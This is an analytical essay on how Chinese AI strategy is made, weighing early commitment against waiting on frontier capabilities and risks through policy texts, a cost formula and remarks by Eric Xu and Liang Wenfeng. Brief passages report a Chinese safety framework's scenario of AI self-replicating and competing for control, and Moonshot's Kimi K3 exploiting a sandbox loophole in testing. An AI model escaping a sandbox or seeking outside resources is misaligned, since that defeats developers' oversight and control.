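# Early action, wait-and-see, and strategy versus execution in Chinese AI planning

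## Who shapes Chinese AI strategy

China has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese researchers, company heads and policy advisers disagree about how to get there. Some want to commit money, people and rules to the most advanced systems now, before anyone can be sure what those systems will do. Others would spread existing tools through the economy, let foreign companies find out what works, and deal with dangers once they are clear. There is also disagreement about whether choosing the right direction at the top matters more than carrying out plans well.

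Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run such models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. In an "open-weight" release, the developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone download, run and adapt the model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

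The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. The translator of the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) added a note about this and chose between the two English words case by case. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind a faulty model, a cyberattack or a chatbot that gives politically unwelcome answers. Until late 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control.

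### Who decides and who advises

Major national decisions start with the Communist Party. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping, leads the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior officials. The Politburo held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions, an expert briefs the leaders and Xi gives a speech, which lower officials then study for guidance. The Party also takes the first step on the five-year plans, which set national priorities. According to the opening page of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, the drafters compiled the current plan from the recommendations of the Party's Central Committee. The legislature, the National People's Congress, then passed it.

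Below the Party leadership, the State Council issues plans to ministries and provinces, and the ministry with the most say over AI has changed several times. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan, set up advisory committees and steered money to research. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which originally managed internet content, became the dominant regulator. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and it runs the register in which companies must file their generative AI services. Companies filed 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

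The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, gained influence after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the Chinese economy slowed. Carnegie's researchers see a small sign of this in the generative AI rules of July 2023, which the NDRC signed second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The State Council later put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI+, the programme to spread AI through the economy and society.

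Two more ministries help shape AI strategy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles manufacturing, telecommunications and much of the standard-setting for devices. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. It deals with *anquan* in the sense of security, specifically espionage and leaks of data and technology.

Most of the best-known Chinese laboratories that build AI models are private. They include DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer; the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent; and the start-ups Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot. The state backs others directly, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

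The state also has influence over private companies. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Party leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings. According to press reports cited by Carnegie, provincial officials in Zhejiang also began to screen DeepSeek's prospective investors, and some of its staff handed in their passports. The current five-year plan, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), commits the state to giving companies a larger part in major decisions on science and technology, and scientists more power over technical routes, money and resources, though it is unclear how far officials will honour this.

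Academics influence policy in several ways, most directly when they are invited to speak to leaders. Qian recounts in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session. Qian also finds that scientists' phrases later appear in official texts. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described the way to AGI as a fusion of generalist and specialist models, and the five-year plan of 2026 calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance together. The similarity suggests that Zhou's idea may have been the source, but doesn't prove it. MIIT had already told its units to plan for both kinds of model in June 2025, so the pairing may have been a common idea by then.

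The CAC's April 2023 draft regulation on generative AI is a better-documented case. It would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version, issued three months later, adopted many of the suggestions. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared phrase, because the draft, the criticism and the final version can be compared.

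Public statements by these scientists need careful reading. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three prominent figures, gives a sensible rule: experts avoid contradicting the Party's settled positions and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't yet decided. The three are Zhou; Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI and professor at Peking University; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped set up its AI research group in 1978. Zhang also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

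### Top-level design

Top-level design (顶层设计) is the official term for planning a whole system from the centre before anyone carries out its parts. Chinese officials borrowed it from systems engineering. It entered Party language in October 2010, when the Central Committee asked for more attention to the top-level design of reform in its proposals for the 12th Five-Year Plan. In November 2013 the Committee called for combining it with "crossing the river by feeling the stones", the older reform-era slogan for learning by trial and error. Official doctrine has included both approaches for more than a decade.

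When the State Council released its AI+ Opinions in August 2025, the NDRC said they were meant to improve top-level design for AI, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The problems the commission wanted to address were disagreement about what AI was for, supply that didn't meet demand, and projects that stalled in the "last mile" before practical use.

Central goals become working plans in stages. The State Council addressed the Opinions to all provincial governments and ministries, and told them to adapt the programme to local conditions under the NDRC's coordination. Ministries can also act on a speech before any such document exists. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes the June 2025 meeting at which MIIT officials studied Xi's latest instructions and turned them into orders to use large models in key industries, build industry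 datasets and expand computing infrastructure.

Provinces and cities then write their own versions, often with numerical targets. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, responded to the AI+ campaign with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), a city plan dated 31 July, repeats the national adoption target for 2030 almost word for word and adds a local target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core "intelligent economy" industry.

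Officials have strong reasons to join in, since a visible AI project can attract investment and show their superiors they are competent. After 2017, cities competed for companies and talent with subsidies and research parks. Carnegie's researchers add that the state didn't need new funding mechanisms, because officials redirected existing government venture capital funds towards AI. An average of 238 of these funds were created each year between 2013 and 2018.

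Ideas also pass from local governments to the national government. In May 2023 the Beijing municipal government published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", three years before nearly the same words appeared in the national five-year plan.

### Three texts

The State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to achieve major breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

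Leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. But Johnson quotes a line from the plan on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence" in that line, 通用人工智能, is now used to translate AGI. Qian argues that in 2017 a reader could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest idea.

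**The AI+ Opinions.** The slogan "AI+" first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国“人工智能+”行动“路线图”来了*. Before the Opinions came out, Carnegie's researchers called it a rallying cry with no assigned responsibilities. The State Council dated the Opinions 21 August 2025 and released them five days later. They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation.

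The best-known figures are the targets for adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", which is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035 there is only a general aim that China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

It is not entirely clear what the percentages count. Smart terminals are devices such as the connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables that the State Council lists elsewhere in the Opinions. Agents are software that can carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), adds 等 ("and the like") after these two nouns, so the list is open-ended. It also uses the same wording for both years, although the English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030.

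The State Council doesn't specify what the 70% is a share of. It could be people, households, firms or devices in use, and these would be very different achievements. A factory that has reorganised production around agents might count no more than a person whose new phone has an AI assistant built in. In 2026 MIIT and other ministries introduced a national standard on AI terminals that may supply part of the definition. The 赛迪研究院, a research institute under MIIT, describes the standard as fixing the concept, the grades of intelligence and the test methods. This helps define an AI terminal, but doesn't settle whose use of one counts towards the target.

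According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, and the government published it the next day. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, describes the plan as a central document guiding Chinese policy through 2030 and the first five-year plan since the American-led controls on advanced chips.

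AGI appears in half a sentence in chapter 12, which deals with computing power, algorithms and data. After encouraging innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence, the drafters add "explore paths for the development of artificial general intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The next sentence concerns general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones. Because the two terms appear in consecutive sentences, Qian concludes that AGI here means something beyond today's general-purpose models, a point the 2017 wording left open.

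The phrase carries no date, budget or measure of success, and analysts dispute how far it commits Beijing. Comparing it with the wording elsewhere in the plan helps show how strong the commitment is. The National People's Congress calls for AI+ to be "fully" implemented and for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. The commitment to very large computing clusters is weaker, as officials are to study the case for building them. The plan's much-quoted "extraordinary measures" apply to a list of core technologies that begins with integrated circuits and machine tools and doesn't name AI models. The plan mentions general intelligence once more, in a box of frontier research projects. The entry on brain science there ends with the task of building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统), also without a deadline.

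## What early action and wait-and-see mean

The five-year plan's brief mention of AGI leaves open how much China should commit, and how soon.

Early action is the position that China should commit resources or rules to frontier AI before the capability or danger is evident. Wait-and-see is the position that China should hold back large commitments until others have shown what works or what is dangerous. Committing means doing something that is hard to undo, such as building a computing cluster, moving a laboratory's best staff onto one project or passing a binding law. A capability becomes evident when someone has a working system that outsiders can try, and a danger becomes evident through an incident or a repeatable test. Even a well-argued forecast doesn't make either one evident.

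Waiting in this sense can still involve a lot of activity. A company can rapidly sell AI tools to factories, and a ministry can pay a small team to read foreign safety research, without either making a large bet on frontier AI.

"Early action" and "wait-and-see" are descriptive labels, and no Chinese speaker is known to divide the field into these two camps. Earlier Chinese debates about AI did have labels. DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* covers one from about 2019 over "alternative routes" and "overtaking on the curve", a racing image for passing a rival at a technological turning point. That debate was about which path to take rather than when to commit.

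It is just as hard to find a speaker who openly says that choosing a direction matters more than carrying it out. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, came closest at a summit on 10 January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he said that Chinese teams execute well but that few of them bet on new paradigms. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), which appears to translate the same discussion, a speaker names chip production and the weak Chinese market for business software as constraints, then calls "subjective factors" more important. This is a complaint about too little appetite for risk, which falls short of a general claim that direction matters more than execution.

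### When to commit, and to what

When to commit and what to commit to are separate questions, though arguments about Chinese AI often merge them. Someone can favour funding a frontier model early and making rules against a frontier danger late, or the reverse.

| | Early action | Wait-and-see |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Pay for frontier research and training before anyone can show what the results will be worth | Deploy and improve proven models, and invest heavily once others have found the path |
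| **Risks** | Write rules, tests and emergency plans for dangers that nobody has yet observed | Regulate harms that have appeared, and adopt foreign safety methods once they work |

Several Chinese founders take the early position on capabilities. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, instead backed off from building foundation models, the large general models that other products run on.

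The CAC took an early step on AI risks in September 2024, when it oversaw the release of a safety framework. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that the drafters refused to rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with people for control. This was early action because the drafters were not responding to an incident, but it was mild because naming a scenario obliges a developer to do very little.

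Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, interviewed for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), gives the clearest description of a wait-and-see approach to AI risks. He thinks Chinese laboratories are more serious about AGI than most observers believe, but see themselves as fast followers, who let others work out an approach first and then quickly copy and improve on it. He says they leave the hard problems of security and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) to the Americans and expect to borrow the solutions. He describes himself as an outlier in this view.

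Some people don't fit neatly into either group. On a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, argued that many practical uses don't need a model on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and that smaller models could do well in particular niches (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*). This is a reason to hold back on frontier training. But he also said Chinese companies and universities should increase their efforts to narrow the gap with OpenAI. ByteDance's video generator, PixelDance, had been ahead of its rivals until OpenAI showed Sora that February, and his first feeling on seeing Sora was that ByteDance had to move quickly. On the same panel, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, favoured early investment in both capabilities and safety.

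### A planning rule

A small calculation helps to show what each side has to believe. It is only an illustration, with five quantities:

- *c* is the cost of preparing now.
- *p* is the chance that the capability or danger arrives within the planning period.
- *k* is the cost of responding late.
- *d* is the further loss that the delay causes, such as a lost market or damage from an accident.
- *q* is the chance that early work goes in the wrong direction and turns out to be useless.

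A country that waits pays nothing unless the capability or danger arrives, in which case it pays *k* + *d*. Its expected cost is *p*(*k* + *d*). A country that prepares pays *c* whatever happens. If its early work went in the wrong direction, it is no better placed than the country that waited, so it must add *pq*(*k* + *d*). Preparing is the cheaper choice when

*p*(1 − *q*)(*k* + *d*) > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose preparation costs 10, a late response also costs 10, the delay causes a loss of 40, and early work has an even chance of going wrong. The left side is *p* × 0.5 × 50, or 25*p*, which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 40%. If the loss from delay is only 5, the left side is 7.5*p*, which is always below 10, so waiting is better even if the capability is certain to arrive.

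| Invented case (*c* = 10, *k* = 10) | *d* | *q* | Prepare if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Delay does little harm | 5 | 0.5 | never |
| Early work is well aimed | 40 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Early work is badly aimed | 40 | 0.8 | never |

In the last row, preparing breaks even only when arrival is certain. So two planners can agree on how likely AGI is and still disagree about whether to prepare, if only one of them trusts early research to find the right direction.

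### Which quantities are in dispute

The disagreement about *p* is the easiest to find in print. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but think "takeoff", when AI progress could outrun human control, is a long way off. He attributes this to their limited compute and slower progress, and says policymakers seem to agree. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories see an existential threat as distant. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University calls the usual timelines for AGI too optimistic. These are impressions and opinions, not survey results, so it is unclear how widely people in the field share them.

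*p* is also ambiguous in a way that matters a lot for risks. A Chinese engineer may be right that no Chinese model will become dangerous soon, but an American one could still harm China. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, as NDTV reports.

Fast followers think *k* is small. If American laboratories solve the alignment problem and the solution can be copied, a Chinese laboratory that starts late spends less on alignment than the pioneers did. This requires the Americans to publish their methods and the methods to work on Chinese models. Neither is certain, and companies that find the best safety techniques may have commercial or national-security reasons to keep them private.

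Li Hang and Zhang disagreed about *d* without using the term. Li said that other search companies still had opportunities even with Google dominating search, so a company could arrive late and survive. Zhang expected general models to absorb the specialised products, which would make arriving late very damaging.

The cost of preparing, *c*, depends heavily on what the preparation is for. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan (about 52 billion dollars) over three years to cloud and AI hardware. Lu warns of serious long-term problems if such heavy investment in compute and chips continues without milestone breakthroughs. A government can draft a safety framework in a few months with some officials and outside experts, although strict rules would impose costs on companies. In the starting case above, reducing *c* from 10 to 1 lowers the threshold for *p* from 40%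 to 4%. So a person can consistently think AGI is unlikely this decade, oppose a giant training run, and support early work on the risks.

The dispute over *q* is mostly about large language models. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who think it unwise to rely on large models alone to reach AGI. If they are right, a country could spend heavily on these models early and gain little.

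Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, raised a similar worry at the 2024 panel. He asked whether researchers were missing better paths because everyone had settled on the transformer. He gave the example of the electric car, which could compete with petrol cars early in the last century, then lost out, and is now doing very well. Li Hang replied that some alternative designs look good at small scale, but none had beaten the transformer at larger scale. Xue's example also complicates the definition of *q*, because an investment that looks misdirected after ten years may prove right after a hundred, though that doesn't help a laboratory that has to raise money this year.

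Early rules can also be flawed. The CAC's April 2023 draft was unworkable, but the mistake did little harm because the agency could still change the text.

### What the rule leaves out

People learn from preparation even when it goes in the wrong direction, and the rule leaves this out. Li Hang said in 2024 that Chinese companies had mastered the scientific principles of large models, which were basically public, but had not yet fully mastered the engineering. A team that has trained a large model on the wrong design has still learned how to clean data, keep thousands of chips running together and find out why a training run failed. That experience makes *k* smaller later, so the case for early action on capabilities is stronger than the formula suggests. Safety work may bring a similar benefit, since people who have built one test for dangerous behaviour can probably build the next one faster.

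The rule also covers only two choices, a full programme now or nothing, although planners can take small reversible steps. In the starting case with *p* changed to 30%, waiting has an expected cost of 15 and the full programme 17.5, so the rule favours waiting. But if a pilot study costing 2 would reveal the right direction in time to act on it, the study and a well-aimed programme would together cost 12, less than either option. Real pilots rarely give such a complete answer, but even a partial one can justify the cost of a pilot.

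In economics, "option value" is the value of keeping a choice open while more information comes in. It is often a reason to delay, because a planner who hasn't yet built a data centre can still decide against it. But a pilot study also has option value, since it gives the planner a choice that would not otherwise exist. Delay loses its option value if the choice would no longer be available after waiting, for example because trained researchers have left for other companies or foreign suppliers have stopped selling the necessary chips.

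Waiting also depends on noticing the signal to stop waiting. Suppose *p* is 50% and the other numbers stay as they were. Preparing now has an expected cost of 22.5. A planner who waits for a reliable warning, and can still run the same programme after it comes, does better, with an expected cost of 17.5. If the planner misses some warnings, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the planner misses two out of three. (All of this assumes that the warning comes early enough. A warning that arrives along with the damage is no help.)

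People also differ in what they count as a warning. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit each new safety incident or mathematical result into a story about how close AGI is, while China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, Chinese leaders should be less prone to false alarms, but they could also be slower to connect a series of small incidents that point the same way.

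In regulation, the timing problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A society can change a technology most easily when it is new, but at that stage it can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of how people work and live, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the terms used above, *q* is high at the beginning and *k* is high at the end. The AI+ programme makes the second half of the problem more pressing in China, because if it meets its 2030 adoption target, correcting a flaw in how agents work will be much harder then than now.

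The rule also takes *p* as given, which assumes that preparing has no effect on what arrives. That is roughly true of a small company watching OpenAI, but it is doubtful for a laboratory building frontier models, because more investment in capabilities makes both the capability and its dangers more likely. Early action on capabilities can therefore strengthen the case for early action on risks.

### Eric Xu's remark

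Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), Huawei's rotating chairman, gave an answer that tests these definitions. At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, a journalist asked him what he thought of calls to slow frontier AI development, such as the one Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, had made days earlier.

Xu said that American providers have massive computing power, so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese providers cannot. He added that "maybe" Chinese providers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks, according to *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard. He also wanted to balance developing AI with managing its risk.

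The Chinese version is firmer. Huawei published the exchange on 5 October, and in the account carried by 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu says Chinese providers "need to speed up" (需要加快步伐). The "maybe" comes only in the next sentence, where he says they might then come to feel as the leading American providers do. The two versions therefore support different readings of Xu, either as a firm advocate of acceleration or as someone thinking aloud.

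By the definition above, Xu isn't clearly a supporter of early action on capabilities, although he sounds like one. He wants Chinese companies to match the more powerful models that American companies have already built. Pursuing a capability that others have demonstrated is fast following, however quickly a country does it. Early action would mean committing to something that no laboratory had yet shown to work.

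He is closer to wait-and-see on risks. He describes developers coming to feel danger by building stronger models, which suggests that concern will come after capability. But he never said that safety work should stop until developers feel that danger, and his call for balance is evidence against that reading.

Experience with powerful models would probably reduce *q*, because researchers who have seen a model misbehave know better which safeguards to build. But training those models also increases *p*, the chance that the misbehaviour happens. This trade-off might be good for a danger that appears gradually and does little harm at first, but very bad for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system.

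Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) rejects the conclusion altogether. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, she calls accelerating the race the wrong answer for both countries and points out that China has already had warnings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox (a closed test environment) during cybersecurity testing, and a DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang Wenfeng calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". If she is right, Xu's premise is out of date, because Chinese developers can already study the risk in their own systems and don't need a more powerful model to experience it.

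Huawei also has an interest in the answer, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models and would gain from faster development. For now, this incentive is probably weaker than it looks, since Xu also said at the conference that Huawei couldn't make enough equipment to meet domestic demand.

### AGI belief and scepticism

English-language writing on China is more often about whether Chinese leaders and companies are "AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines this as believing that AI systems that surpass people in essentially all relevant kinds of thinking are possible and likely to arrive within years rather than decades, which would justify large-scale investment. In early 2025 it staged an imaginary debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, which the Skeptic won on government policy. The Skeptic's evidence included an MIIT funding round that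 listed AGI beside the metaverse and humanoid robots and described data centres of only 1,024 graphics chips, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China would "not blindly follow trends".

Some of this evidence is out of date. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors shows Liang devoted to building AGI. Thompson also reports that more Chinese researchers are publishing on AI that governs its own improvement. Johnson argues that AGI is a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. In any case, omitting AGI from a policy is weak evidence of scepticism. Gong Ke of Nankai University said at Davos that Beijing sees the importance of AGI and chips even though the AI+ text leaves them out, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy*.

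Belief in AGI is mainly a belief about *p*, but a planner also needs the other four quantities. The laboratories Chorzempa describes believe in AGI but are content to follow others on alignment and security, because they expect a late response to take few resources. An official can doubt that AGI is near and still want rules for it, because the possible loss is enormous and the rules impose little burden.

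"AGI" can also mean different degrees of power. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. A company could sincerely aim for human-level AI and see little reason to prepare for anything beyond it. The same post reports that *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 of an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival, without calling for a slowdown. An author can therefore take the danger seriously and still leave open what to do about it and when.

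### Control and speed

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, offers another way to divide Chinese policy. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans are debating safety against speed, meaning how fast frontier capabilities should advance relative to the ability to test and secure them. She writes that the dominant tension in China is between control and speed. Control means the Party's command over information, data and social order, and speed includes adoption as well as model development.

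Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the control side, and the NDRC and MIIT on the speed side. Local officials add to the pressure for speed because they want to build computing infrastructure and show high adoption. She says the mapping is imperfect. For instance, MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework.

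This division is about what officials want to protect or promote, and timing is a separate matter on each side. The NDRC can push hard for factories and hospitals to adopt existing models while it waits for others to prove the worth of frontier research, which combines speed in Lee's sense with wait-and-see on capabilities. On the control side, Chen Yixin warned in his September essay that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. His remedies included better risk monitoring and tighter governance of online information. He was asking the state to prepare for a harm that might happen, which is early action on a risk, though one unrelated to AGI.

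A smaller community in China focuses on the frontier risks that dominate the American discussion. Lee includes the Ministry of Science and Technology, which helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. She finds that this community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. But Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are, though they frame and rank them differently.

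## The case for building frontier capabilities early

The case for investing early in frontier AI has four steps. General models will take over the tasks that companies now build specialised products for. A laboratory that gets ahead can use its own models to speed up its research, so each advance helps it make the next. The chips, electricity and trained people behind a frontier model take years to build up. A country that starts late therefore can't catch up just by working harder.

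In the planning rule, the first two steps raise *d*, the loss from delay, and the third raises *k*, the penalty for responding late. None of the three lowers *q*, the chance that early work goes in the wrong direction.

### General models and specialised ones

Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI disagreed about the first step at the March 2024 Beijing panel. Li pointed out that Chinese internet companies had done very well in applications over the previous decade, and he saw similar openings in office assistants, robots, scientific research and entertainment. Zhang warned that past success might not be repeated, saying, "This time may be really different from before." He said that earlier AI systems each did one thing, but the goal was now generality. He added that each new OpenAI release put some companies out of business, because a feature of a large model now did the work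 of a whole product.

In Bit Wise's translation, Li answered that if GPT-4 and a small model both get 90 points on a task, the small one may be the better buy. Zhang thought the choice was more likely to be between a specialised model with 70 points and a general one with 90, and he said that translation software had "died" after ChatGPT. Li replied that some American firms had found GPT-4 expensive to adapt to their field, with poor results. Zhang responded that GPT-4 hadn't reached 90 points there yet. This makes his prediction hard to test, since he could explain any specialised product that survives by saying that the general model isn't good enough yet.

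Zhang also offered an explanation for why so few new AI products had appeared in the year after ChatGPT. He recalled Apple's Newton, an early handheld computer that failed because its handwriting recognition was poor. When users expect 90% and the technology delivers 60%, he said, the product is worth roughly nothing. If he was right, a country gains little by spreading models through the economy before they meet users' expectations, so it has to build capability first.

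This step is weak because using a general model doesn't require building one. A firm that makes hospital software can use an open-weight model without paying to train it. So even if general models absorb everything else, China needs only reliable access to a good one, which is a much weaker requirement than being first. But that access depends on the developer's willingness to keep publishing, which is a reason to want at least one strong laboratory in China.

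### Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors

The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's May 2026 meeting with potential investors is the most detailed recent evidence of how a Chinese laboratory head thinks about building frontier capabilities early. It spread across Chinese social media that July. DeepSeek did not officially confirm it, according to the South China Morning Post (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and Bloomberg hadn't verified it either (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

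There is still good reason to think the transcript is broadly genuine. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), in the National Business Daily, reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the May meeting and the content. A month before the leak, a source had described the meeting to Jiang and Chen and said that Liang repeatedly stressed AGI (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*). People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round after the leak, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments.

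The exact words and numbers are less reliable. 虎嗅, in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), warns that the text came from speech-recognition software, was then tidied by an AI system, and doesn't separate the speakers. Some sentences are plainly garbled. In one, Liang talks about training a model as large as "AI", where he must have named a company or a model.

In the transcript, Liang commits to something nobody has built yet. He describes AI progress as a staircase. Last year's step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and this year's is agents. The next is continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends. He expects a model that can do this to research and build its own successor, a point he calls a singularity. The last step is robots. By the definition used earlier, this is early action on capabilities. Liang's interest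 in it dates back to at least July 2024, when he said in an interview quoted in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) that AGI might take two, five or ten years.

His reasons differ somewhat from the four steps, and he says little about being locked out. He compares today's markets to sesame seeds and a later opportunity to a watermelon, and thinks a company that fights for the seeds wastes its attention. He also thinks a laboratory with better technology can win the simpler markets almost without trying. He said DeepSeek put so little effort into its consumer chatbot last year that at one point the company hardly wanted to maintain it, but the users wouldn't leave.

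Liang has also limited what DeepSeek would lose if he is wrong. He told the investors that learning is a problem, not a technology, and that many techniques might solve it, so DeepSeek doesn't depend on a single method. That lowers *q*. He also said that if progress stopped tomorrow, the company could put all its effort into selling access to its existing models, which might be enough to support a listed company. That lowers *c*, the cost of preparing. A ministry that builds a huge computing cluster for one purpose doesn't have that fallback.

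According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's nearly four-hour conversation with investors. The investors had come to ask about money, so this is weak evidence of what Liang thinks about those dangers. But it does show that someone can act very early on capabilities without offering any view on risks.

### What has held since 2024

Zhang predicted fairly well what the laboratories would do. Liang told investors that China should put full effort into general agents, starting with coding, and give lower priority to agents for finance or medicine. Qian finds that Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing more in coding agents too. Zhang also said that the transformer was far from its limits. DeepSeek still reports no sign of a ceiling, though Liang says he has never had enough chips to reach one.

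Li's argument about cost assumed that general models would stay expensive. That argument has weakened, though neither man discussed this. Liang now says DeepSeek's prices are so low that doubling them would hardly change how much people use its models. He is describing his own product, but if he is even roughly right, small models need an advantage other than a lower price, such as access to private data or the ability to run on a cheap device.

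But specialised AI still has a place in the five-year plan, and Liang himself expects business demand for the current generation of AI to grow quickly and then level off. The prediction about chips failed most clearly. Li called the computing bottleneck "relatively short-term", and the panel as a whole worried more about talent. More than two years later, Liang calls computing resources the biggest gap between China and the United States.

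### Does a lead compound?

The second step is the most important because a country that is behind can close an ordinary lead. But if AI systems can do AI research, a better model produces the next model sooner, and that one produces its successor sooner still.

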